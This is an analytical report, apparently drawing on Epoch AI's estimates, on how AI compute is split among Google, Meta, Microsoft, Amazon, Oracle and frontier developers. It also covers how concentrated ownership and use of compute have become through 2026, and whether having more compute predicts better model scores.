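| Google | 46% for Google DeepMind and Gemini, about a third for cloud customers, about a fifth for other Google products | Google's statement about its cloud business, and Epoch AI's judgement |
| Meta | about half for frontier AI, half for recommending posts and adverts | Analysts' estimates |
| Microsoft | up to about half rented to OpenAI | OpenAI's total, minus its other suppliers |
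| Amazon | roughly 25–40% for Anthropic | Size of two campuses |
| Oracle | at least a third for OpenAI | Size of the Abilene campus |

(The last three rows assume that about three-quarters of the chips these companies owned were running, as Epoch AI estimates for Meta.)

### Google

About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expected the share to be just over half in 2026, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. It is unclear whether she was measuring compute in chips, electricity or money.

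Google Cloud's half is not all for outside customers. It also runs most of the Gemini services that Google sells to businesses, and Epoch AI counts that compute as DeepMind's. The other half covers DeepMind's research, Gemini in consumer products, and everything else Google does with AI. DeepMind's share of the total is therefore

Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + (1 − Cloud's share) × DeepMind's part of the rest.

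Epoch's central values are 50% for Cloud's share, 35% for DeepMind's part of it and 57% for DeepMind's part of the rest. The result is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46%. Applied to the 3.4 million H100e that Google probably had running, these values give the following division:

| Use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Cloud: outside customers, including Anthropic | 1.1 million |
| Cloud: Gemini for businesses | 0.6 million |
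| Elsewhere: DeepMind's research and consumer Gemini | 1.0 million |
| Elsewhere: adverts, recommendations and other products | 0.7 million |

The 35% comes from a comparison with Google's rivals. Epoch thinks Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and Anthropic was probably using under 1 million H100e for all its inference. Therefore, Gemini for businesses is unlikely to have needed more than 1 million H100e, or a little over half of Cloud's compute, and probably needed much less.

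The 57% is closer to a guess. One clue is the "Alphabet-level activities" item in Google's accounts, mostly shared AI research, which came to nearly $17 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute, and used roughly 900,000 H100e for that work. Google pays less for compute because it designs its own chips and owns its data centres, so DeepMind could plausibly have had as much compute for research alone.

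The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40% of Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement. If half goes to Cloud and 40% to training, only 10% is left for consumer Gemini, adverts, YouTube and everything else. Adverts brought Google $82 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and the systems that choose them must need a lot of compute. The 40% looks too high unless it includes work that Google assigns to Cloud.

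Epoch's 90% range for DeepMind is wide, at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, because Google's running fleet could be 2.6 to 4.6 million and DeepMind's share of it could be 32% to 67%. The uncertainty about the share matters slightly more. Using the central fleet estimate, DeepMind would have 1.1 million H100e at a 32% share and 2.3 million at 67%.

Google can also change how it divides its chips fairly quickly. Ashkenazi said at a conference that each part of the company forecasts its needs, and that managers compare the expected returns and reallocate chips during the year if demand changes (Alphabet, 2026). This is easier because Google mostly uses TPUs internally and can move work between them.

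In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "compute constrained in the near term", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He told investors in July that Google first reserves the compute it needs for frontier models, then divides the rest between its cloud business and products such as Search and YouTube. Within Cloud, Google gives priority to running its own models. It increasingly offers TPUs in other data centres to customers who want bare chips. DeepMind's part of Cloud has therefore probably grown since 2025.

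Google has begun renting GPUs to make up the shortage. From October 2026 it pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 of them, according to Epoch AI. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, almost four times the price Epoch assumes CoreWeave charges for a Blackwell. Pichai justified such short-term deals by saying they let Google keep large cloud customers who will stay for years.

### Meta

Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so it divided its chips between frontier AI and its social networks. The recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram are large AI models, and some take thousands of GPUs to train. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits these systems with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent watching Instagram videos, so Meta has a strong financial reason to keep using chips for them.

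In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast estimated that Meta used 50–60% of its GPUs for recommendations. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division. Epoch AI estimates the division's share at 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls the evidence rough.

Meta's statements don't narrow down the split between generative AI and recommendations much. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI, but the core business includes non-AI spending. For example, if 70% of capital spending went to AI and 49% to generative AI, recommendations would get only 21%, less than a third of the AI spending.

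The estimate also leaves out Meta's in-house MTIA chips, most of which rank posts and adverts. Adding 100,000 H100e of these chips would lower the frontier division's share of Meta's own compute by about three percentage points.

Meta has since put much more emphasis on frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg hired well-known researchers at great expense in 2025 and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". The growth of Meta's Prometheus cluster in 2026 equals about two-thirds of the compute the frontier division is thought to have had at the start of that year. The even split is probably out of date, although Meta must also have bought chips for recommendations in 2026.

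If Meta uses the compute it rents for frontier AI, then frontier AI's share of its total compute is even larger. Meta rented little at first. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that Meta was paying the company at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the contract's eventual rate.

### Microsoft

OpenAI, the largest known user of Microsoft's chips, may have been using about half of them at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e in total, of which Oracle supplied about 255,000 at Abilene. OpenAI also appears to have provided 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, or about $1.6 billion a year, which is enough to rent roughly 130,000 H100e at 2025 prices. If Microsoft supplied all the rest from its own chips, OpenAI was using nearly 1.4 million of the 2.6 million H100e that Microsoft probably had running.

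The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI had other suppliers and Microsoft also rents a lot of compute. Epoch AI says Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that paid CoreWeave about $3.7 billion in 2025, or 72% of CoreWeave's revenue. Microsoft may have passed some of that capacity on to OpenAI.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models itself for customers of its Azure cloud. Epoch's high estimate is that this takes a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, or about 440,000 H100e. Together, the two uses could have taken up to 70% of Microsoft's running chips, leaving the rest for other Azure customers, Microsoft's own models and its other AI products.

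Microsoft also develops large models, but Epoch AI considers this work less mature than Google's or Meta's and does not know how much compute it takes. Microsoft is clearly short of capacity, since it rents billions of dollars' worth of GPUs despite being Nvidia's largest customer.

### Amazon and Oracle

Anthropic used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI is right about Anthropic's power capacity and half of that capacity was Trainium2. Epoch AI estimates the capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, so Anthropic's Trainium2 chips would account for 0.7 gigawatts, or 58% of the roughly 1.2 gigawatts that all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would draw.

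That percentage depends on the assumption of one half. Epoch considers anything from 35% to 70% plausible, which would give Anthropic between 40% and 80% of the Trainium2 chips. The campuses are better evidence. New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e, all or nearly all of it for Anthropic. A site in Mississippi had another 200,000 or so, which at least one analyst says is also for Anthropic.

Based on the two campuses, Anthropic appears to have had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium, or about 27–38% of all the AI compute Amazon had running, including its Nvidia chips. Anthropic also rents some of those Nvidia chips, so its total share could be higher.

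Oracle does not develop frontier models, so it has little reason to keep chips for itself. At the end of 2025, its Abilene site alone held about a third of its running compute, all of it for OpenAI. OpenAI's share has probably risen since, because Abilene now has about as much compute as Oracle owned in total then. Oracle's other AI customers have included xAI, which trained Grok 2 on 20,000 of Oracle's H100s. Meta has reportedly signed a $20 billion contract with Oracle.

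### Who is using a chip that runs Claude on Amazon's cloud?

A business can buy access to Anthropic's Claude from Anthropic or from a cloud company. Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026), Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Google offers Gemini through Vertex. In each case the cloud company runs the model on chips it owns or rents, often for its own customers.

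Whether to count these chips as the developer's is debatable. The developer may earn money from them, but it may not be able to move them to research when it wants to train a new model. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it treats Anthropic and OpenAI differently.

When customers buy Claude through another company's cloud, Anthropic counts the full price as its own revenue, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Epoch therefore counts the chips that serve these customers as part of Anthropic's compute. The cloud companies' share was reportedly $360 million in 2025. Epoch estimates that they keep 20–40% of sales, so total sales would have been between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch uses about $1 billion and concludes that serving Claude through these clouds took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. With sales of $1.8 billion, the figure would be closer to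 20%.

OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from these services and did not pay for the compute, so Epoch leaves the chips out of OpenAI's total. OpenAI has received no share since the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. Azure can now run OpenAI's models on a large number of chips without adding to OpenAI's revenue or to Epoch's count of its compute.

Anthropic looks somewhat closer to OpenAI than it would if both companies' chips were counted the same way. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to host a developer's models is better for estimating how much of the world's compute runs frontier models, but leaving them out is better for estimating who can train the next large model, because the developer does not control them. The same problem arises within Google, because a chip running Gemini on Vertex belongs in both Google Cloud's half and DeepMind's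 total.

### How much of the world's AI compute do the leading developers use?

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. These developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta. By contrast, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute.

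Epoch estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million H100e between them. That was 20–30% of the compute in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's compute, and Epoch assumed that their frontier divisions used half of it, which added roughly 15 percentage points.

Epoch's more detailed estimates from September support this. They add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were running, assuming installation takes one quarter. If DeepMind and Meta's division were both at the top of their ranges, the share would rise to only 48%.

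A longer delay brings the five developers' share closer to half. With a delay of two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million H100e, Google's and Meta's running fleets also shrink, and the five developers' share comes to about 47%. Adding OpenAI's models on Azure could then push it just over 50%. The share is likely, but not certain, to be less than half, and the best single estimate is around 40%.

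That leaves about 10 million H100e for everything else. By the estimates above, Google's other products and Meta's recommendation systems used about 1.5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 1 million, not all of which were running. Epoch does not divide up the remainder, but suggests it includes chips used by smaller developers of language models, by companies running models that anyone can download, and for AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. The remainder also includes the chips used for Microsoft's and Amazon's own models.

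### Has 2026 changed this?

OpenAI and Anthropic have almost certainly increased their share of the world's running compute in 2026. Together they had about 18% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected each company's compute to roughly quadruple during 2026 and the world total to roughly triple. If both forecasts are right, the two companies will have about 24% at the end of the year.

The two companies' spending suggests a similar figure. Together they are spending roughly $90 billion a year on compute, if OpenAI is keeping to its plan, which is enough to rent about 7 million H100e at 2025 prices. If chip sales continued to grow at their earlier rate, perhaps 33 million H100e were running worldwide in September, so the two companies would have had just over a fifth. Rental prices have risen since 2025, so this share is more likely to be too high than too low.

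The combined share of all five developers is harder to update because neither Google nor Meta has disclosed a new split. If the other three kept the 20% they had in 2025, the total would now be about 42–44%, still below half. Some of the year's largest deals, such as SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, do not affect the total because they move chips from one of the five to another.

World compute could also grow more slowly than Epoch assumed. Bogaart and colleagues projected that hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026. Epoch estimates that this spending's recent growth of about 70% a year is enough to increase compute two- to threefold. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold while OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled theirs, those two would hold 29% of it, and the five together could hold close to half.

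OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They would also have to outbid other users for much of it, because many existing chips are committed under long contracts. Once they held most of the world's compute, theirs could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

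## How have the companies' shares changed since 2020?

The five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google gained the most in 2025. CoreWeave and xAI each grew from almost nothing to 3–4%. The evidence is weaker for earlier years, and there is too little for 2020 and 2021 to calculate shares.

### 2020 to 2022

The only data for the first years are announcements of single clusters and the companies' total spending. Microsoft announced in 2020 that it had built a 10,000-GPU supercomputer for OpenAI. Meta described its 16,000-GPU Research SuperCluster in 2022, and CoreWeave ended that year with 17,000 GPUs, most of them weak. Each number is a minimum for one company, and none of them covers Google, which had been installing TPUs for years and may well have owned the most compute.

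Capital spending is also a poor guide to the companies' shares of AI compute. The five hyperscalers spent $162 billion in 2022, according to Voronoi, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue from all its customers that year was only about $15 billion, so more than nine-tenths of the hyperscalers' spending must have gone on other things. Oracle's capital spending doubled in 2022, for example, and Epoch AI notes that SemiAnalysis attributes this to a general move into cloud computing.

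The share of the world's data-centre capacity in companies' own on-premises sites fell from 56% in 2018 to 32% by early 2026, when hyperscale operators had 48%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Network World. These figures cover data centres of every kind, not just those used for AI.

The gap in the early data has little effect on today's shares. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that AI chips made up 70–83% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2022, and that an A100 cost $10,000–15,000. Those assumptions imply sales of 0.7–1.2 million A100s, equivalent to 0.2–0.4 million H100s. Even if one company had bought them all, they would have made up at most 2% of the compute that existed at the end of 2025.

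### Microsoft's early lead

Epoch AI's quarterly series starts in 2022 with Nvidia's chips and adds TPUs from 2023. In 2023, the compute sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $3.6 billion to $18.4 billion.

Microsoft probably bought the most H100s in this rush, but there is little direct evidence for 2023. The analysts' estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips date from 2024 and early 2025, and Epoch AI extends them to earlier years with wider margins of error. Its older estimate put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue between 2022 and mid-2024 at 12% to 25%, and Meta's at 7.5% to 15%. The evidence for 2024 is much better. Omdia estimates that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips that year, more than Meta and Amazon combined.

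Even then, Microsoft led only in Nvidia chips. Google's TPUs had probably already put it slightly ahead in total compute.

### Who gained in 2025?

This table gives rough shares of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and 2025.

| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20% | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 19% | 17% |
| Meta | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | about 11% | 12% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 5% |
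| Five hyperscalers | about 67% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 4% |
| xAI | about 2% | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 27% | 22% |

(Rounding explains why some columns do not add up exactly. The 2024 figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are Meta's holdings scaled by each company's share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales, plus Amazon's own chips. The same calculation for 2025 comes within a tenth of Epoch AI's totals.)

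Google's share grew because of its TPUs. *Google's Compute Domination* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that Google's TPU fleet grew 11.5-fold in the seven quarters to the end of 2025. The world total grew about 8.5-fold over the same period. Cuofano also says that by then Google was installing more compute in a quarter than xAI had built in its whole history. This is plausible, since Google received TPUs equivalent to about 300,000 H100s in October 2025 alone.

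Microsoft's compute almost tripled in 2025, but the world's total tripled, so Microsoft's share of it fell slightly. The company had no large supply of its own chips to add to its Nvidia purchases. The fall may not be real, because Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales is an assumption.

Oracle's late rise is much clearer in its spending than in its share of all AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's capex was about $7 billion in both 2022 and 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle leased over two gigawatts of US data-centre capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company. Most of it still had to be built. Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales rose from about 5% to 7–8%, but its share of all AI compute rose by less than a percentage point, because Google's and Amazon's own chips also added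 to the total.

CoreWeave had about 44,000 H100s at the end of 2023, around 2% of the world's compute. It doubled its share in 2024 and then grew about as fast as the other companies. xAI's holdings appeared more suddenly. It rented from Oracle until September 2024, when Epoch AI records 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1. Its 3% share in the table could be as much as 6% if SpaceX is the company that Nvidia reclassified in August 2026.

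The companies whose recorded share fell were mostly Chinese. Chinese companies bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s before US export controls began in 2022. According to Epoch AI, they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time. Including smuggled chips would raise it to 7–13%, and at the top of that range their share may have hardly fallen.

### Why did 60% become 63%?

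In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the five hyperscalers' combined share had risen from about 60% at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. It has since revised those figures to 63% and 71%, most likely because it had been counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, an error it corrected on 15 April.

*The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives world totals of 2.5 million H100e for early 2024 and 21.3 million for the end of 2025, which appear to be Epoch AI's figures from before the correction. The five hyperscalers owned about 14.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 67% of that year's total. Subtracting the roughly 1 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted twice lowers the total to about 20.2 million and raises their share to 71%.

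The same explanation works for early 2024. If the five companies' 1.5 million H100e were 63% of the total instead of 60%, the original total was about 120,000 H100e too high, which is roughly what Oracle would have owned at the time. The correction therefore raised the share at both ends of the series and widened the increase from about seven percentage points to eight.

### Is the increase real?

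About half of the increase came from custom chips. TPUs and Amazon's own chips grew from around 15% of the world's compute to 24%, and all of them belonged to hyperscalers. If the five companies' share of all other chips had stayed the same, their combined share of all compute would still have reached about 67%. This part of the increase is fairly certain, because even Epoch AI's low estimate of the number of TPUs implies very fast growth.

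The other half depends on who bought Nvidia's chips, which can be checked separately against Nvidia's accounts. In the table Nvidia published in May 2026, the Hyperscale group's share of data-centre revenue averaged about 47% in the year to January 2025 and 54.5% in the following year. The restated table also shows an increase.

The five companies' joint share is unlikely to have been 71% already in early 2024. They would have had to own about 66% of the chips other than TPUs, while Epoch AI's figures imply 57%. Nvidia said in mid-2024 that cloud providers accounted for roughly 45% of its data-centre revenue. Adding Meta's 11% gives 56%, which is also well below 66%.

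The size of the increase is much less certain. Epoch AI starts the comparison in 2024 because it had less than a year of earlier TPU data, which made the joint share unstable. Its early-2024 count still leaves out TPUs from before 2023. Every 100,000 H100e of these older TPUs would raise the early-2024 share by about 1.5 points and barely change the later one. The final share would be about 69% if the hyperscalers bought 54.5% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025, instead of nearly 60%. An increase of four or five points is as plausible as one of eight, but no increase would require several errors in the same direction.

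### An index of concentration

A joint share treats five equal companies the same as one giant and four small ones. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) instead, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The sum of the squared percentage shares is 10,000 if one company holds everything, 5,000 if two companies hold 50% each, and 100 if a hundred companies hold 1% each. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones.

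| Owner, end of 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.8% | 615 |
| Microsoft | 17.2% | 296 |
| Amazon | 12.4% | 154 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 5.2% | 27 |
| Five hyperscalers | 71.1% | 1,224 |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 6.9% | 25 |

The remaining owners add at most about 90 to the index, counting all the Chinese companies as one and assuming that none of the others is larger than CoreWeave. The index is therefore between 1,250 and 1,340. About eight equal-sized companies would produce the same index, a number found by dividing 10,000 by the index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

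Google accounts for half of the index, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of its TPUs. The five companies contribute about 1,140 points if Google's total is at the low end of its 90% range, and about 1,340 if it is at the high end. Google is also the reason concentration rose in 2025. Based on the rough shares above, the five companies contributed about 1,080 points at the end of 2024. Google's contribution then grew by around 200 points, while Microsoft's fell by 70.

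### Why are these not market shares?

These percentages measure how much equipment each company owns, while a market share measures how much of what customers buy comes from each company. Meta owned 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and rented out none of it, and Google kept more than half of its compute for its own use. The antitrust threshold is therefore useful for judging how large the number is, but it doesn't show whether any company has too much power over prices.

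The companies rank differently by cloud revenue. Amazon had 28% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 15%, according to Synergy figures in TechTarget's *GenAI drives $119B cloud revenue in Q4*. Google had about half of Amazon's share, although it owned twice as much AI compute. These figures include storage, databases and ordinary computing, so they are not shares of the AI compute market.

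The technology analyst Carmi Levy told Network World that hyperscalers can influence prices and terms when they are "essentially the only game in town". Testing that claim would require each company's share of the AI chips available to rent. That measure would exclude Meta, lower Google's share, and raise the shares of Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out nearly all their chips.

### Has concentration of ownership peaked?

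The five hyperscalers' combined share has probably fallen recently. Nvidia told investors that growth in the quarter to January 2026 "was led by the rest of our Data Center customers". On its restated figures, quarterly sales outside the Hyperscale group more than doubled between then and October, while sales to the group grew by about 40%.

Custom chips have the opposite effect. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and most of them went to Google.

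By a rough calculation, the five hyperscalers' joint share of all compute would have fallen from 71% to about 66% by September 2026. This assumes that their own custom chips made up 22% of the compute sold in the first nine months of the year, that they bought 51% of the rest, and that world sales kept growing at their earlier rate. (The 51% is the Hyperscale group's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, minus about five points for SpaceX.) They would then have bought about 62% of the new compute. To stay at 71%, they would have had to buy 63% of the chips that weren't their own.

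The size of this fall depends partly on which companies count as hyperscalers. Klein adds SpaceX to the usual five, which gives a fall in joint share from about 74% to 70%. Klein reports that the six companies were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, three times the rate at the start of 2025. They are still buying more chips than ever, but other companies are growing faster from a smaller base. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* describes both hyperscalers and neoclouds as building on a huge scale in the US.

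AI developers' own purchases will lower the hyperscalers' share a little further. Anthropic buys some equipment directly, partly to depend less on its cloud suppliers, according to its stock prospectus, which Klein quotes. If Anthropic ends up owning the 600,000 TPUs planned for 2026, it will hold 2–3% of the world's compute, about as much as xAI did a year earlier.

The decline in the hyperscalers' share could easily reverse. If lenders lost confidence in the neoclouds, which depend on expensive debt, the hyperscalers could keep buying from their profits for longer than the neoclouds could keep borrowing. But the hyperscalers have less room to do this than they used to, because capex already takes up most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI.

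### Use may become more concentrated than ownership

Ownership was much more concentrated than use at the end of 2025. OpenAI, the largest single developer by Epoch AI's central estimates, used about 11% of the compute in operation, and Anthropic used about 7%. Google used about 14%, counting its adverts and other products as well as DeepMind. Meta used about 11% and xAI 4%. These five users contribute only about 500 to the index, compared with more than 1,200 for the five largest owners. Including Microsoft's and Amazon's own use would raise the users' figure, but probably not enough to match the owners'.

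Ownership of compute can also become less concentrated while its use becomes more concentrated. SpaceX joined the large owners when it built Colossus 1, but it then rented the whole site to Anthropic, which already had more compute than SpaceX.

In Dwarkesh's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel predicts that this will go much further. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. He expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He counts the compute used for their models regardless of who owns the chips, including the chips on which Amazon runs Claude for its own customers. If the two companies each used a quarter of the world's compute, they alone would add 1,250 to the index for use, which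 is about the total of the index for ownership today.

Patel's figures for 2026 and 2027 would not be enough to give the two developers a majority. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If the two developers took 30% of the 2026 addition and 45% of the 2027 addition, they would have 31.5 of the first 80 gigawatts. To reach half of all 150, they would need 62% of the 2028 addition. Newer chips do more work per watt, so gigawatts added later provide more compute. If each year's chips did 1.5 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, the developers would need 56% of the 2028 addition to have half the compute added over the three years. For the forecast to hold, their share would therefore have to jump again in 2028, a year for which far fewer contracts exist.

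In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies grow faster than the industry and their combined share passes half in early 2029, slightly later than Patel's date. Epoch AI presents this as arithmetic, not a forecast.

Patel argues mainly that OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid everyone else. He says compute costs about $10–15 million per megawatt a year, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its models. Other companies would make more money by renting their chips to Anthropic than by using them.

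But even with a high return on the chips that serve customers, Anthropic might not be able to pay much more for all of its compute, because much of it goes to research and training. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so at twice the price, the same compute would have cost more than its entire revenue. Patel thinks the two developers would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to take 70% of the world's compute, so their revenue per megawatt would have to keep rising quickly. He accepts that it might not, for example if regulation or safety concerns kept them from releasing their best models.

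The owners would also have to agree to sell that much of their capacity, and Patel himself doubts that Google, Meta or Amazon would. Google already reserves compute for its own frontier models before it divides up the rest. Google and Meta together owned more than a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could still reach a majority without Google's and Meta's chips, but they would need most of what everyone else has.

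## Does more compute put a company ahead in AI?

Among the five US developers with the most compute, those that used more at the end of 2025 generally had better models. The pattern has since weakened. In December 2025 Anthropic was using about a third less compute than OpenAI, and eleven months later Anthropic set a record on a leading index of AI capability.

The idea that compute puts a company ahead can mean at least three things:

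- Companies that own more AI compute have better models.
- Developers that use more compute have better models.
- Developers that use more compute in one year have better models the next year.

Owning more compute does not put a company ahead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, yet their models lead. Microsoft and Amazon owned the most compute after Google at the end of 2025, but neither is known for a leading model of its own.

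### Compute used and model scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. About eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), according to Bogaart and colleagues. The table shows each developer's best listed score and Epoch AI's estimate of the compute that developer used for research, training and inference.

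| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 (90% range) | ECI, end of 2025 | ECI, April 2026 | ECI, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 154.7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | at least 169 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 153.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 149.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 156.3 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
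| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | – | 154.6 (Muse Spark) | – |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 147.1 (Grok 4) | 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | – |

(A dash means that the comparison has no score for that developer. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company says how it divides its chips.)

At the end of 2025, the four developers with ECI scores ranked in the same order by compute and by score. Two unrelated rankings of four companies would be identical one time in 24.

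For all five developers, a rank correlation measures how well the two orders match. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks. In April 2026 Anthropic and DeepMind had swapped places and the other three were where their compute would put them. Σd² is therefore 2, and ρ is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders match that well.

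That result may be too favourable, because the April column leaves out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of the index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). If Mythos Preview was also the best model overall, the correlation falls to 0.7.

The autumn scores test the third version of the claim, that one year's compute predicts the next year's lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the top two models on the index were Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. If Fable 5.2 was first and Meta and xAI were still fourth and fifth, the rank correlation between the companies' scores and their compute in December 2025 was 0.7. Fourteen of the 120 possible rankings of the five companies would give a correlation at least that high, so this one could easily be chance.

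The autumn rankings of Meta and xAI are guesses. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 22.6% on spreadsheet work in *DAYJOB*, a set of tests from Surge AI, which sells training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 22.9%. Meta may therefore be closer to the leaders than fourth place suggests.

### What can five developers show?

The ranking of the five companies by compute is uncertain. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind, and about a two-thirds chance that Anthropic used more than Meta. It is much more certain that OpenAI used more than Anthropic and that xAI used the least.

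The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a range of 152 to 161 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 145 to 154 for Grok 4, so even the ranges for the first and last scores at the end of 2025 overlap. The top model can also change with the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work but reports that it is poor at software engineering.

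A more basic problem is that developers with a lot of compute tend to have other advantages too. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. Ranking these four by age predicts their scores at the end of 2025 almost as well as ranking them by compute, and gets only the order of OpenAI and DeepMind wrong. Older developers have had more time to hire researchers, collect data and find customers, and the comparison cannot separate those advantages from the effect of their chips.

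Evidence from five developers is enough to reject the claim about ownership. It gives some support to the claim about use, but it cannot show how much better a developer's models would be with twice the compute.

### What does extra compute buy?

The best-known reason to expect more compute to help a company is that a model generally improves when its developer trains it with more computation. Researchers call the regular relationship between training compute and model performance a scaling law.

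Developers also need compute to test new training methods on smaller models, and most of these methods fail. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research compute on such experiments rather than on the final training of the models it released.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the trade-off with a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

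software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling compute alone would make progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling both compute and labour would double the speed. Both matter because progress depends on researchers having ideas and using chips to find out which ones work. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli's main conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

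The rest of a developer's compute runs finished models for users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. More of this compute does not make the model better, but it lets the developer serve more customers, offer more for free and give the model longer to work on each answer. In April 2026 the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand despite record spending, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

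### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta looks like the clearest counterexample, because it owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used, yet its models were weaker. Much of this mismatch is explained by Meta using about half of its chips to choose which posts and adverts to show. Counting only the other half, Meta ranked fourth in compute, and it also ranked fourth by ECI in April 2026.

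Muse Spark, the model behind that April score, did about as well as OpenAI's best model had four months earlier. Before Muse Spark, Meta had greatly increased its frontier division's compute and spent heavily on hiring researchers, so it is hard to say which helped more.

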